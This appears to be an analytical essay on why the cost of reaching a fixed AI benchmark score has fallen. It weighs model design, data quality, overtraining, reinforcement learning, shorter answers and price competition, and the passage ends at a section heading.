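An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into separate blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment from an online debate about algorithmic progress, describes DeepSeek-V3, whose router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. One further expert handles every token, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

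Bojie Li's study suggests that the other 634 billion parameters help the model store facts. Li asked open models of known size 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Such a model seems to store facts more like a dense model of its full size, while doing only as much computation as a much smaller one.

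Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3 gives a rough idea of the compute saved at a given level of general ability. Epoch AI called DeepSeek-V3 the best open pretrained model of its time, and estimated that it took a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek-V3 also takes less compute to run, at about 74 billion calculations per token. The largest Llama 3 model does about 810 billion, 11 times as many, because it is dense, meaning it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

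However, the comparison with Llama makes DeepSeek look especially efficient. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, criticised the 405-billion-parameter Llama for needing hundreds of times more computing resources than other models. Besides using experts, DeepSeek compressed the key-value cache, which leaves room for larger batches, and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. It is therefore unclear how much of the 11-fold difference comes from the experts alone.

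### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better training text and better model design. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The 2019 text came from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from much more of the web, from which a trained classifier had picked out the pages likely to improve a model.

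On a set of ten fairly easy tests, better data reduced the training compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so they multiply to a total reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, better data accounts for two thirds of the gain.

These training runs were tiny, using at most 10^19 calculations, and they left out everything after the main training. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. If so, the benefit is greatest for small models, which set the lowest cost at an established score.

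### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also make up for a smaller model with more training text. Xiao and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, three times as many per token as running the model. According to the formula, a smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more tokens.

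Suppose that α and β are both 0.3 and that the other constants make 20 training tokens per parameter the cheapest ratio for training. Each of these models then reaches the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations to train | Calculations per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.4 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 | 70 billion |
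| 20 billion | 10.7 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 40 billion |
| 10 billion | 266 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 20 billion |

The 20-billion-parameter model takes 2.2 times as much computation to train as the 70-billion-parameter one, but 3.5 times less to run. It makes up for the extra training computation after serving about 7 trillion tokens. This approach, which developers call overtraining, makes training less efficient and inference more efficient, so a measure of one can be a poor guide to the other.

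Until 2022, developers built models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla model made a better ratio of text to model size famous, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch to it as the correction of a single mistake. Patel and Han estimate that current frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, because their developers want to save on inference.

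Overtraining can't keep cutting costs at the same pace. In the table, halving the model from 70 billion parameters to 35 billion takes 20% more training, while halving it from 20 billion to 10 billion takes 12 times more. Below about 7 billion parameters, no amount of training text is enough to match the original performance. Labs that already overtrain heavily have probably used up most of this saving, so further reductions in size have to come mainly from better data and methods.

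### Reinforcement learning after the main training

After pretraining, the main training on text, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, an automatic grader or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The number of parameters stays the same. If reinforcement learning raises a small model's score from 60% to 75%, it can replace a larger model that also scores 75%.

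Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, so comparing loss with test results gives some idea of what the stage adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Most of that rise must have come after pretraining.

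OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 against 149. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but a 12-point gap is hard to attribute to settings alone.

Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning, which adds tokens to every answer and offsets some of the saving. Reinforcement learning also works best on problems that a computer can grade. All of Epoch's benchmarks can be graded this way, so costs on them may have fallen faster than costs for work with no answer key.

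### How fast do models shrink?

The fastest estimate comes from Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To build the reference scale, Xiao and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve of loss against size. They then used larger open models to link loss to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

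They applied the measure to 29 open base models, meaning models straight after pretraining. The highest density achieved to date grew as e^(0.007t), with t in days, so it doubled every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, and Bojie Li gives its doubling time as about 3.5 months. These doubling times correspond to 12-fold and 11-fold growth in density a year.

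Density probably overstates the saving from smaller and better-trained models. Taken at face value, the Densing Law explains nearly the whole 13-fold fall in cost. Combined with a 2-fold contribution from chips and serving software, it would explain a fall of more than 20-fold, and something else would have to be pushing prices up to leave a fall of only 13-fold.

One reason is how effective parameters are defined. The reference model is trained on at most 1 trillion tokens, while newer models are trained on far more, and extra size can only partly make up for missing data. Under the formula behind the table above, a reference model would need 250 billion parameters to reach a loss of 0.50, 690 billion for 0.45 and 3 trillion for 0.40. It could not reach 0.30 at any size. Equal improvements in loss therefore produce larger and larger jumps in effective parameters, even if the model being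 measured has not become any smaller.

The trend also gives strange results over longer periods. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years is a factor of about 1,250, so a model with 56 million parameters should now match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is less than half the size of the smallest model Li used to calibrate the factual test. Li's own illustration of the Densing Law is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. That is a 10-fold reduction over three years, or only 2.2-fold a year. The newer model may outperform the older one, so 10-fold is a minimum, but it is far below 1,250-fold.

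Xiao and colleagues' main example covers a much shorter period. In February 2024, their 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from four months earlier. If that pace had continued, the model size needed for the same performance would have shrunk about 22-fold a year. They also report that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold in about two years, but prices depend on chips and profit margins as well as model size.

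They found that distillation works less well than its reputation suggests. When they compared compressed models with the originals, distillation and pruning (removing parameters from a finished model) had usually produced a smaller model with lower density. The smaller model can still be the cheapest way to reach a modest score, but a developer who wanted that score could often have done better by training a small model well from the start, at least with the methods of 2024.

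### Facts take up space

Li argues that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but factual knowledge cannot. Earlier research estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The year an institution was founded, if it could be any year since 1500, is about 9 bits of information, so storing it takes at least two to five parameters. The year can't be worked out by reasoning, so a better training method doesn't help a model that has no room to store it.

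Li tested this on 100 open models with known release dates. If the Densing Law held for facts, models of a given size would have gained 1.3 percentage points a month on the factual questions. They gained about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 13-fold rate may not extend to tasks that depend on recalling obscure facts. Mathematics and chess puzzles rely mainly on reasoning, and GPQA Diamond also needs some specialist knowledge. The model size needed to recall obscure facts unaided will probably fall slowly, if at all. A small model could look the facts up, but it would then have to read more tokens for each answer.

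### Models for a consumer graphics card

Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The result holds on GPQA, MMLU, a composite index from Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people vote on answers. This is good evidence that a given level of performance needs ever smaller models, because the card's memory limits model size. A 24 GB card can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which takes 16 GB and leaves some room for the key-value cache.

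The limit applies to total parameters, but computation depends on active ones. A dense model with 32 billion parameters does 64 billion calculations per token, only slightly fewer than the 74 billion of DeepSeek-V3, which is 21 times its size. A model that fits on a home computer can therefore need nearly as much computation per token as one that runs in a data centre. The smaller model does need less memory, which lowers serving costs because memory usually limits how many conversations a chip can handle.

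### What training efficiency implies for inference

Most research on algorithmic progress measures the cost of training a model, not of running it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Some of that progress also makes inference cheaper, because a model that needs less training compute is often smaller.

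Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This gives a rough way to convert savings in training compute into savings in inference compute per token, which is roughly proportional to N. If a new method lets a developer shrink N and D equally, a 6-fold saving in training compute cuts both N and inference compute by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Inference compute falls by the full factor of 6 if only N shrinks, and doesn't fall if only D shrinks.

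Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, placed models on one capability scale by linking dozens of benchmarks. They then fitted

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of Llama models whose members differ mainly in scale, and tracked how b rose over time. If ten times more compute adds 10 points, for example, then a year in which b rises by 7.8 points is worth a 6-fold increase in compute. Six-fold a year is in fact the rate they found, as Epoch AI reports.

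Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, because a distilled model gets some of its ability from the compute used to train its teacher. That makes sense for studying training, but distilled models are probably some of the cheapest to run. When they instead compared the training compute of models with similar capability, their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. They considered this method much less reliable.

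*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, uses that direct method and includes distilled models. Catch-up means reaching a capability that somebody else has already reached, but with less training compute. It is the closer match to a fixed-performance cost because both hold the score constant. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The compute needed fell 57-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold by the median line.

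Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6-fold estimate, objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Their makers had, by reputation, used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. Scher removed both models and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still considered the method unreliable, because the individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and thought that newer models were more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks.

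Scher's and Shah's forecasts were closer than one might expect from their argument. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed to reach one particular high score to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected a fall of about 13-fold. Shah agreed that the older estimate of 3-fold a year, which was based only on pretraining, was too low for catch-up.

| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Fall in computation per token, if N and D shrink equally |
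|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main result | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 7.5-fold |

A more relevant objection from Shah is that reasoning models can reach a high score with less training because they do more work on each answer. Scher counted this as progress because inference costs are fairly small compared with the budgets of many people who might misuse a model, so it matters more whether the model can do a task at all. But Scher's figures leave out this extra work, which matters when measuring the cost of an answer.

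Scher's own check found a case where large savings in training and running a model did not lower the price for customers. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. It uses 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so it does 24 times fewer calculations per token. Yet Scher found that the two models cost about the same per token, and that the newer one's answers were more expensive because it wrote many more tokens.

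### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many took "considerably less" and adds that the training totals include reinforcement learning.

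Kaplan had access to the real numbers, so his account is good evidence about training, but it is weak evidence about model size. At 60 training tokens per parameter, 10^26 calculations would train a model with about 530 billion active parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train one with about 170 billion, which would cost a third as much to run. Kaplan was also writing about capability growth at the frontier, whereas the fall in cost is for scores that models have already reached.

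Outside estimates of model size are uncertain. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov cut his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion after reading the new figure. Both guesses depend on assumptions about how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips and what gross margin it earns. A size estimate that assumes a margin can't show how much of a price cut came from a smaller model and how much from a smaller margin.

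### Do the gains depend on scale?

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the earlier LSTM design grows with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, which might reduce the computation needed 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 calculations and 4-fold in one of 10^25.

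Scale dependence can inflate an estimate of algorithmic progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a lab trains a model with 10^25 calculations in one year and 3 × 10^25 in the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods appear to cut the calculations needed by a factor of 3.3. If the lab instead used the new methods with 10^25 calculations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a factor of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain depended on the larger run.

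There is disagreement about how common such methods are. In a separate study of the sources of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues removed six known improvements from a model to measure how much each contributed. The critic who described DeepSeek-V3's layout objects that these were mostly old refinements, and that the study left out the changes in the most advanced open models. The study did not test the finely divided experts, compressed cache or new training methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The objection is fair about which improvements were tested, but it doesn't settle whether the newer methods would help small models as much as large ones.

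If most gains needed a large training run, progress at the frontier would only partly reach cheap models, which tend to come from smaller runs. But two of the causes counter this. Better data may help small models most, and distillation passes on to a student model what a large teacher gained from its scale, which the student could not have gained alone. A method that improves only the teacher can therefore still lower the cost of the student's answers.

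### A range for better models

Ho and colleagues' 6-fold estimate becomes 2.4-fold a year when converted to inference, and the median of Scher's lines is 4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' regression on open models gives 3- to 4-fold, which is fairly close to both. These methods have little in common, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the estimates are about right.

| Better models, per year | Log share of a 13-fold fall | Factor left after chips and serving software (2.1-fold) |
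|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 34% | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 43% | 2.1 |
| 4-fold | 54% | 1.5 |

A higher figure is possible. If better models cut the cost about 6-fold a year, they would account for all of the fall that chips and serving software do not explain. The Densing Law, Scher's weighted average, and Gundlach and colleagues' 12-fold figure for the cheapest models would all put the contribution of better models above that, and the 12-fold figure comes from a method closer to Epoch's. But the Densing Law measures effective size on a scale that stretches at the top, and Scher's average depends on a few very steep lines. The Qwen models are another reason for caution, because their computation per token fell 24-fold while the price per token barely changed.

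## How much comes from using fewer tokens per question?

Shorter answers account for a large part of the saving in some comparisons and none of it in others, and there are too few measurements to give a single overall figure. Price lists don't show this effect because they give the price per token but not the number of tokens in an answer.

Suppose an older reasoning model uses 8,000 tokens to answer a question, at $10 per million tokens, so the answer costs 8 cents. A newer model reaches the same score with 1,000 tokens at $2 per million, or 0.2 cents an answer. The listed price per token fell 5-fold and the number of tokens fell 8-fold, so the cost per answer fell 40-fold. In log terms, using fewer tokens accounts for 56% of the saving.

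Epoch's method captures both changes, so a new model that answers briefly can replace an old one that had to reason at length. Huxiu counts using fewer tokens among the causes of the fall in cost, arguing that better reasoning wastes fewer tokens on approaches that fail.

### What $0.0004 buys from Luna

GPT-5.6 Luna's answers in Epoch's best-known example must be very short. At OpenAI's reduced price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 per question would buy 333 tokens if reading the question were free. Paying for a question of 200 to 400 tokens leaves enough for about 270 to 300 output tokens, which is a paragraph or two of working.

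The older model in the comparison wrote far more, though how much more depends on which model it was. At launch, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for o3 and $4.40 for o3-mini. The table shows what Epoch's $0.30 a question would have bought at each price, and compares it with 300 tokens from Luna:

| Older model | Tokens for $0.30 | Fall in tokens | Fall in output price | Log share of tokens |
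|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 7,500 | 25-fold | 33-fold | 49% |
| o3-mini | about 68,000 | 227-fold | 3.7-fold | 82% |

An answer of 68,000 tokens would be as long as a short novel, which is hard to believe for a multiple-choice question, so Epoch probably used the price of the full o3. If so, shorter answers account for about half of the 725-fold fall. This estimate comes from prices, not from a count of the tokens either model wrote.

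### Token counts at equal scores

Jean-Stanislas Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, compared the number of output tokens used by two OpenAI models that each solved roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting.

The number of tokens per question fell 8.6-fold in eight months, but the cost fell only about 3-fold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. On a log scale, shorter answers account for 196% of the fall in cost, and the higher price per token accounts for −96%. Someone comparing only the token prices would have wrongly concluded that this level of mathematical performance had become more expensive.

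Older data suggest that changes in answer length contributed little to the fall in cost before reasoning models spread. Epoch AI used its records of the tokens processed in each test run to check whether its 2025 study of token prices had missed a change in length. It found that the cost of running the tests had fallen at a similar rate to the price per token, as quoted on the blog Simian Words. If so, the number of tokens per question can't have changed much at a given score.

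This makes sense for scores that models had reached by early 2024. Those models didn't reason at length, so later models had few tokens to save. Shorter answers can cut costs a lot only at scores that a model first reached by writing thousands of tokens per question, a practice that became common after September 2024.

The savings since then have also been uneven. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task on the company's Intelligence Index at maximum effort, only 6% fewer than the 16,000 used by its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol also scored higher, so it could presumably have matched GPT-5.5's score at a lower effort setting and used even fewer tokens.

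Luna is a better guide to the cheaper models. On Artificial Analysis's index, no other model reaches Luna's scores at a lower cost, but some reach them with fewer output tokens. Luna's low cost on this index comes from its low price per token. At maximum effort and its launch price, it cost $0.21 a task, about a fifth of Sol's $1.04. Its price per token was also a fifth of Sol's, so the two models must have used a similar number of tokens overall.

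Output tokens make up a smaller share of the cost on these tasks than on short exam questions. Sol's 15,000 output tokens cost $0.45 at $30 per million, less than half of the $1.04 total. Most of the rest presumably paid for input, since an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps as it works. Halving the output would therefore directly save only about 22%, compared with nearly 50% on a short exam question.

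### Reasoning settings and training for brevity

A reasoning-effort setting lets the customer choose roughly how long a model thinks. The price per token stays the same, so two settings of one model differ in cost only because they use different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes with five or six settings each (Raschka 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Epoch's method can therefore draw on about fifteen combinations from this family alone.

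Luna's score on the Intelligence Index rises from 33.9 at low effort to 47.0 at high and 50.1 at extra high, according to CatalystNeuro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the post's author considered the first model good enough to write code as an agent, scores 37.4. Luna can therefore match it somewhere between low and high effort, and a customer who needs only that level of performance would waste money on higher settings.

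Adjusting how long models think can also make a mid-sized model redundant. For every setting of Terra, the middle GPT-5.6 model, Artificial Analysis found that the smaller Luna thinking longer or the larger Sol thinking less scored higher at no extra cost or equally well for less.

Developers can train a model to be brief by including length in the reward that it receives during reinforcement learning. A simple version is

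reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − λ × thousands of tokens written

where λ sets the penalty for length. With a penalty of 0.05, for example, a 400-token attempt loses 0.02 and a 4,000-token attempt loses 0.20. The chances of success below are invented:

| | Chance of being right, 400 tokens | Chance of being right, 4,000 tokens | Average reward, 400 tokens | Average reward, 4,000 tokens |
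|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 92% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Hard question | 10% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Training would favour the short attempt on the easy question and the long one on the hard question, so a single penalty can teach a model to use more tokens only on problems that need them. If λ were only 0.002, training would favour the long attempt on both. A developer can create several effort settings by telling the model which setting applies and using a heavier penalty for lower settings.

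OpenAI rewarded the GPT-5.6 models for efficiency as well as success, though it has not published the formula. Anthropic made a similar change earlier. According to Denain, it substantially reduced the length of Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

A model can also need fewer tokens because it does more reasoning before writing each one. Denain points out that models' ability to reason within a single forward pass (the run through the network that produces one token) appears to be improving exponentially. This might let a model immediately answer a question that used to need a page of working. But reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, and the improvement may depend on larger models, whose tokens cost more. The FrontierMath comparison looks like an example of this tradeoff between fewer tokens and a higher price per token.

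### Ord's case that the cost will persist

The highest scores have often required more tokens, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that this will continue. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he writes that developers had relied on ever more pretraining to improve models, but since late 2024 they have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, then let them reason for longer.

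Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more computation per answer. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition. As Denain reads them, 100 times more computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

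The 10,000 is a round figure; taken literally, the readings imply about 4,300, because a 60-point gain at 33 points per hundredfold increase requires a 100^(60/33)-fold increase. Either number supports Ord's conclusion that reinforcement learning gave impressive gains because it started from a very low base, and that further increases on this scale will soon be impractical. Most later gains from this approach would then need many times more reasoning tokens per answer.

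Denain accepts much of this. Reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so the first model to do such a task is expensive to run. But Denain doubts that the task will stay expensive, because the cost of any given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex software task cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a 10-fold annual decline would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

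Denain also questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts contain few points, and the company removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. However, Ord found broadly similar results when comparing later models. Better training methods could also steepen the slope for reinforcement learning. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

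Denain's argument about falling costs is stronger than Ord's, and Roodman's later estimate of 13-fold a year supports it. Denain cautioned, though, that very small models may never have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Neither Denain's reply nor Roodman's estimate addresses Ord's other point, that each new top score may cost more than the last one did when it was new.

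### Why both can happen at once

Ord and Denain are mostly describing different prices. Suppose that a 70% score is the best available this year, and that a new model reaches 90% next year by reasoning for much longer:

| Score | Cost per question this year | Cost per question next year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70% | $1.00, the best available | $0.10 |
| 90% | not yet possible | $3.00, the best available |

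A customer who always wants the best answer will pay three times as much next year, while one content with a score of 50% or 70% will pay a tenth as much. Epoch's rate measures the change in what the second customer pays, and its data include the 90% score only once a model reaches it.

The o1 chart also helps explain why the number of tokens needed for a given score can fall so quickly once a model has reached it. If accuracy rises 60 points with 100 times more tokens, a tenfold increase raises it 30 points. A better-trained model that scores 10 points higher at every token count can therefore match the old score with about 2.2 times fewer tokens (10^(10/30)), and one that scores 30 points higher can match it with ten times fewer.

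Using fewer tokens per question could partly explain why costs fall fastest when a score is new. The first model to reach a score may use very long reasoning to do so, which leaves later models room to use far fewer tokens. Its price may also include a brief premium, as Roodman and Bye suggest.

Spending to get the highest scores may well keep growing. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they used on any task in training. Tillman expects better handling of long texts and teams of cooperating agents to extend this. Developers could then buy higher scores with longer runs, without waiting for a better model.

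Some of the growth in token use comes from longer tasks. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the computation an AI needs should rise roughly in proportion to the task's length. A program twice as long takes about twice as many tokens to write, even if the model is just as efficient. This matters more for Ord's related work on the rising cost of AI agents, which now attempt longer tasks, than for Epoch's benchmarks, where the questions stay the same size.

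### Is there a share for shorter answers?

Token counts for the models on Epoch's cost frontier would show directly how much of the decline comes from using fewer tokens. The cost of the cheapest run at each score and date equals the number of tokens times the average price per token. Fitting a trend to each factor would split the 13-fold rate exactly, because their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the cost. Roodman and Bye link to the data and code behind the estimate, but their summary doesn't include this split.

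The comparisons above aren't enough to estimate how much of the overall fall in cost comes from using fewer tokens per question. The figures for Luna and FrontierMath each come from a single pair of models, and commentators probably chose those pairs because the savings were striking.

For open models, it isn't clear that answers became shorter. If chips and serving software cut costs 2.1-fold a year, and better models cut them 3- to 4-fold, the price of an answer should have fallen 6- to 8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* found that it fell only 4.6-fold for open models on GPQA Diamond. Answers growing 1.4 to 1.8 times longer each year would explain the difference. Such growth is plausible for 2024 and 2025, when many open models became reasoning models. Zhu's finding that reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell also suggests that answers grew longer. But errors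 in the other estimates are large enough to explain the difference too.

The other causes put a rough ceiling on how much shorter answers contribute on average. If better models contributed 3-fold a year, a factor of about 2.1 would remain for shorter answers and lower margins together. If margins contributed nothing, shorter answers would account for about 28% of the 13-fold fall in log terms. That ceiling rises to 37% if better models contributed only 2.4-fold a year and falls to 17% if they contributed 4-fold.

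## How much comes from price competition and lower margins?

Shrinking margins probably cut the price of an answer by only 1.1- to 1.4-fold a year, or 5% to 13% of the 13-fold fall in log terms. Competition may matter more than that, because it also affects costs and determines who benefits when they fall.

Suppose a company spends 4 cents to serve an answer and sells it for 10 cents. A rival starts selling equally good answers for 5 cents, the company matches the price, and its gross margin falls from 60% to 20%. Now suppose the company also responds to the rival's success by switching to a smaller model a year earlier than planned, which cuts the serving cost to 2 cents and the price to 2.5 cents. Competition caused both price cuts, but in the accounting identity only the first counts as a change in margin, while the second counts as a saving in computation per token.

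Competition can also lower prices when margins don't change. If serving costs fell 6-fold, a company with no rivals could keep charging 10 cents, and its margin would rise from 60% to 93%. With rivals, it has to pass the saving on to customers. A margin that stays at 60% for three years has a log share of zero, even if the price would hardly have fallen without competition.

### How far can margins fall?

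Costs can keep falling for years, but a margin can fall only so far before the company sells at a loss. This limits how much of the fall margins can explain:

| Gross margin at the start | Gross margin three years later | Fall in price | Per year | Log share of a 13-fold annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5-fold | 1.14-fold | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 4-fold | 1.59-fold | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold | 2.08-fold | 29% |
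| 80% | −100% | 10-fold | 2.15-fold | 30% |

Even a large fall in gross margin, from 80% to 20%, explains only a factor of 4 in a three-year fall of 2,197-fold. Chips, serving software and better models leave a factor of 2.1 a year unexplained, or about 9 over three years. For lower margins to explain all of that, a 90% margin would have to fall to less than 10%. If margins started at 80%, prices would have to fall to about half the cost of serving.

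A one-off price cut makes up a larger share of the fall over shorter periods, because the total fall is smaller. A 4-fold cut is 27% of two years' fall at the average rate. Many of the scores in Epoch's data are less than three years old, so the average share could be higher than 18%.

The seller also changes over time. The cheapest way to reach a score might be an OpenAI model one year and a Chinese open model the next. The difference between the two sellers' margins then affects the cost of reaching that score, and it can be large even if neither company changes its own margin.

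### The price war of 2024

In May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for $0.14 per million input tokens. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5, and in July it released the smaller GPT-4o mini at $0.15. According to Du, competition began to drive price cuts with these launches.

Du's statistical evidence is a Chow test, which compares a single trend line fitted to the logarithms of 60 prices with two separate lines, one for prices before a given date and one for prices after it. If two lines fit much better than one, the trend probably changed at that date. Du tried many dates and found that two lines improved the fit most at 1 May 2024, with 16 prices before it and 44 after. The test statistic was 5.74, and Du reports a p-value of 0.005.

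That p-value would be right if the date had been chosen in advance. Searching for the best date makes a large improvement more likely by chance, and standard tables that allow for the search put the 5% threshold at about 5.9. Du's result is just below that. The date is also uncertain, since 1 July 2024 scores nearly as well, at 5.29.

Even a clear break in the trend would not show that competition caused it, because DeepSeek-V2 and both OpenAI models were new products that may have cost less to run. Du's productivity index rose 4.1-fold during 2024, and Du credits almost all of that rise to better technology, although the break test attributes price changes in the same months to competition. The index, like Du's residual, is calculated from prices, so thinner margins would also raise it. Roodman and Bye's coarser evidence also suggests that prices had been falling at about the same pace since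 2021, with no acceleration in 2024.

The evidence that the market became less concentrated is clearer. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du finds that the index for AI inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within eighteen months.

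A textbook model gives some idea of what this could do to margins. If companies sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to supply, then

average margin = H ÷ e

where H is the index divided by 10,000 and e is the percentage by which customers reduce their use when the price rises 1%. With e at 1, Du's figures imply that the average margin fell from 46% to 21%, which would lower prices 1.5-fold. With less price-sensitive customers, at an e of 0.57, the margin would fall from 80% to 37%, and prices 3.2-fold. These are 5% and 15% of three years' fall in log terms. AI models are not identical products, so the model is only a rough guide, but it gives results well inside the earlier limit.

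### Several sellers of the same model

An index of developers' shares misses some of the competition, because several companies can host the same open model. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. American hosts such as Fireworks also sell access to it, which limits what Moonshot can charge.

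According to TechNode (2026), the bank UBS estimates that Chinese models are often priced at 10% to 20% of foreign alternatives, while their sellers earn gross margins of 20% to 40%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the price gap comes from margins. Suppose a foreign model sells for $1 and a Chinese one for 15 cents, and the Chinese seller's margin is 30%, so its cost is 10.5 cents. If the foreign seller's margin is 40%, its cost is 60 cents, and margins account for 8% of the gap in log terms. If the foreign margin is 70%, the cost is 30 cents and margins account for 45%. In both cases most of the gap comes from lower costs, though some of it may come from lower quality.

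### Price moves in 2026

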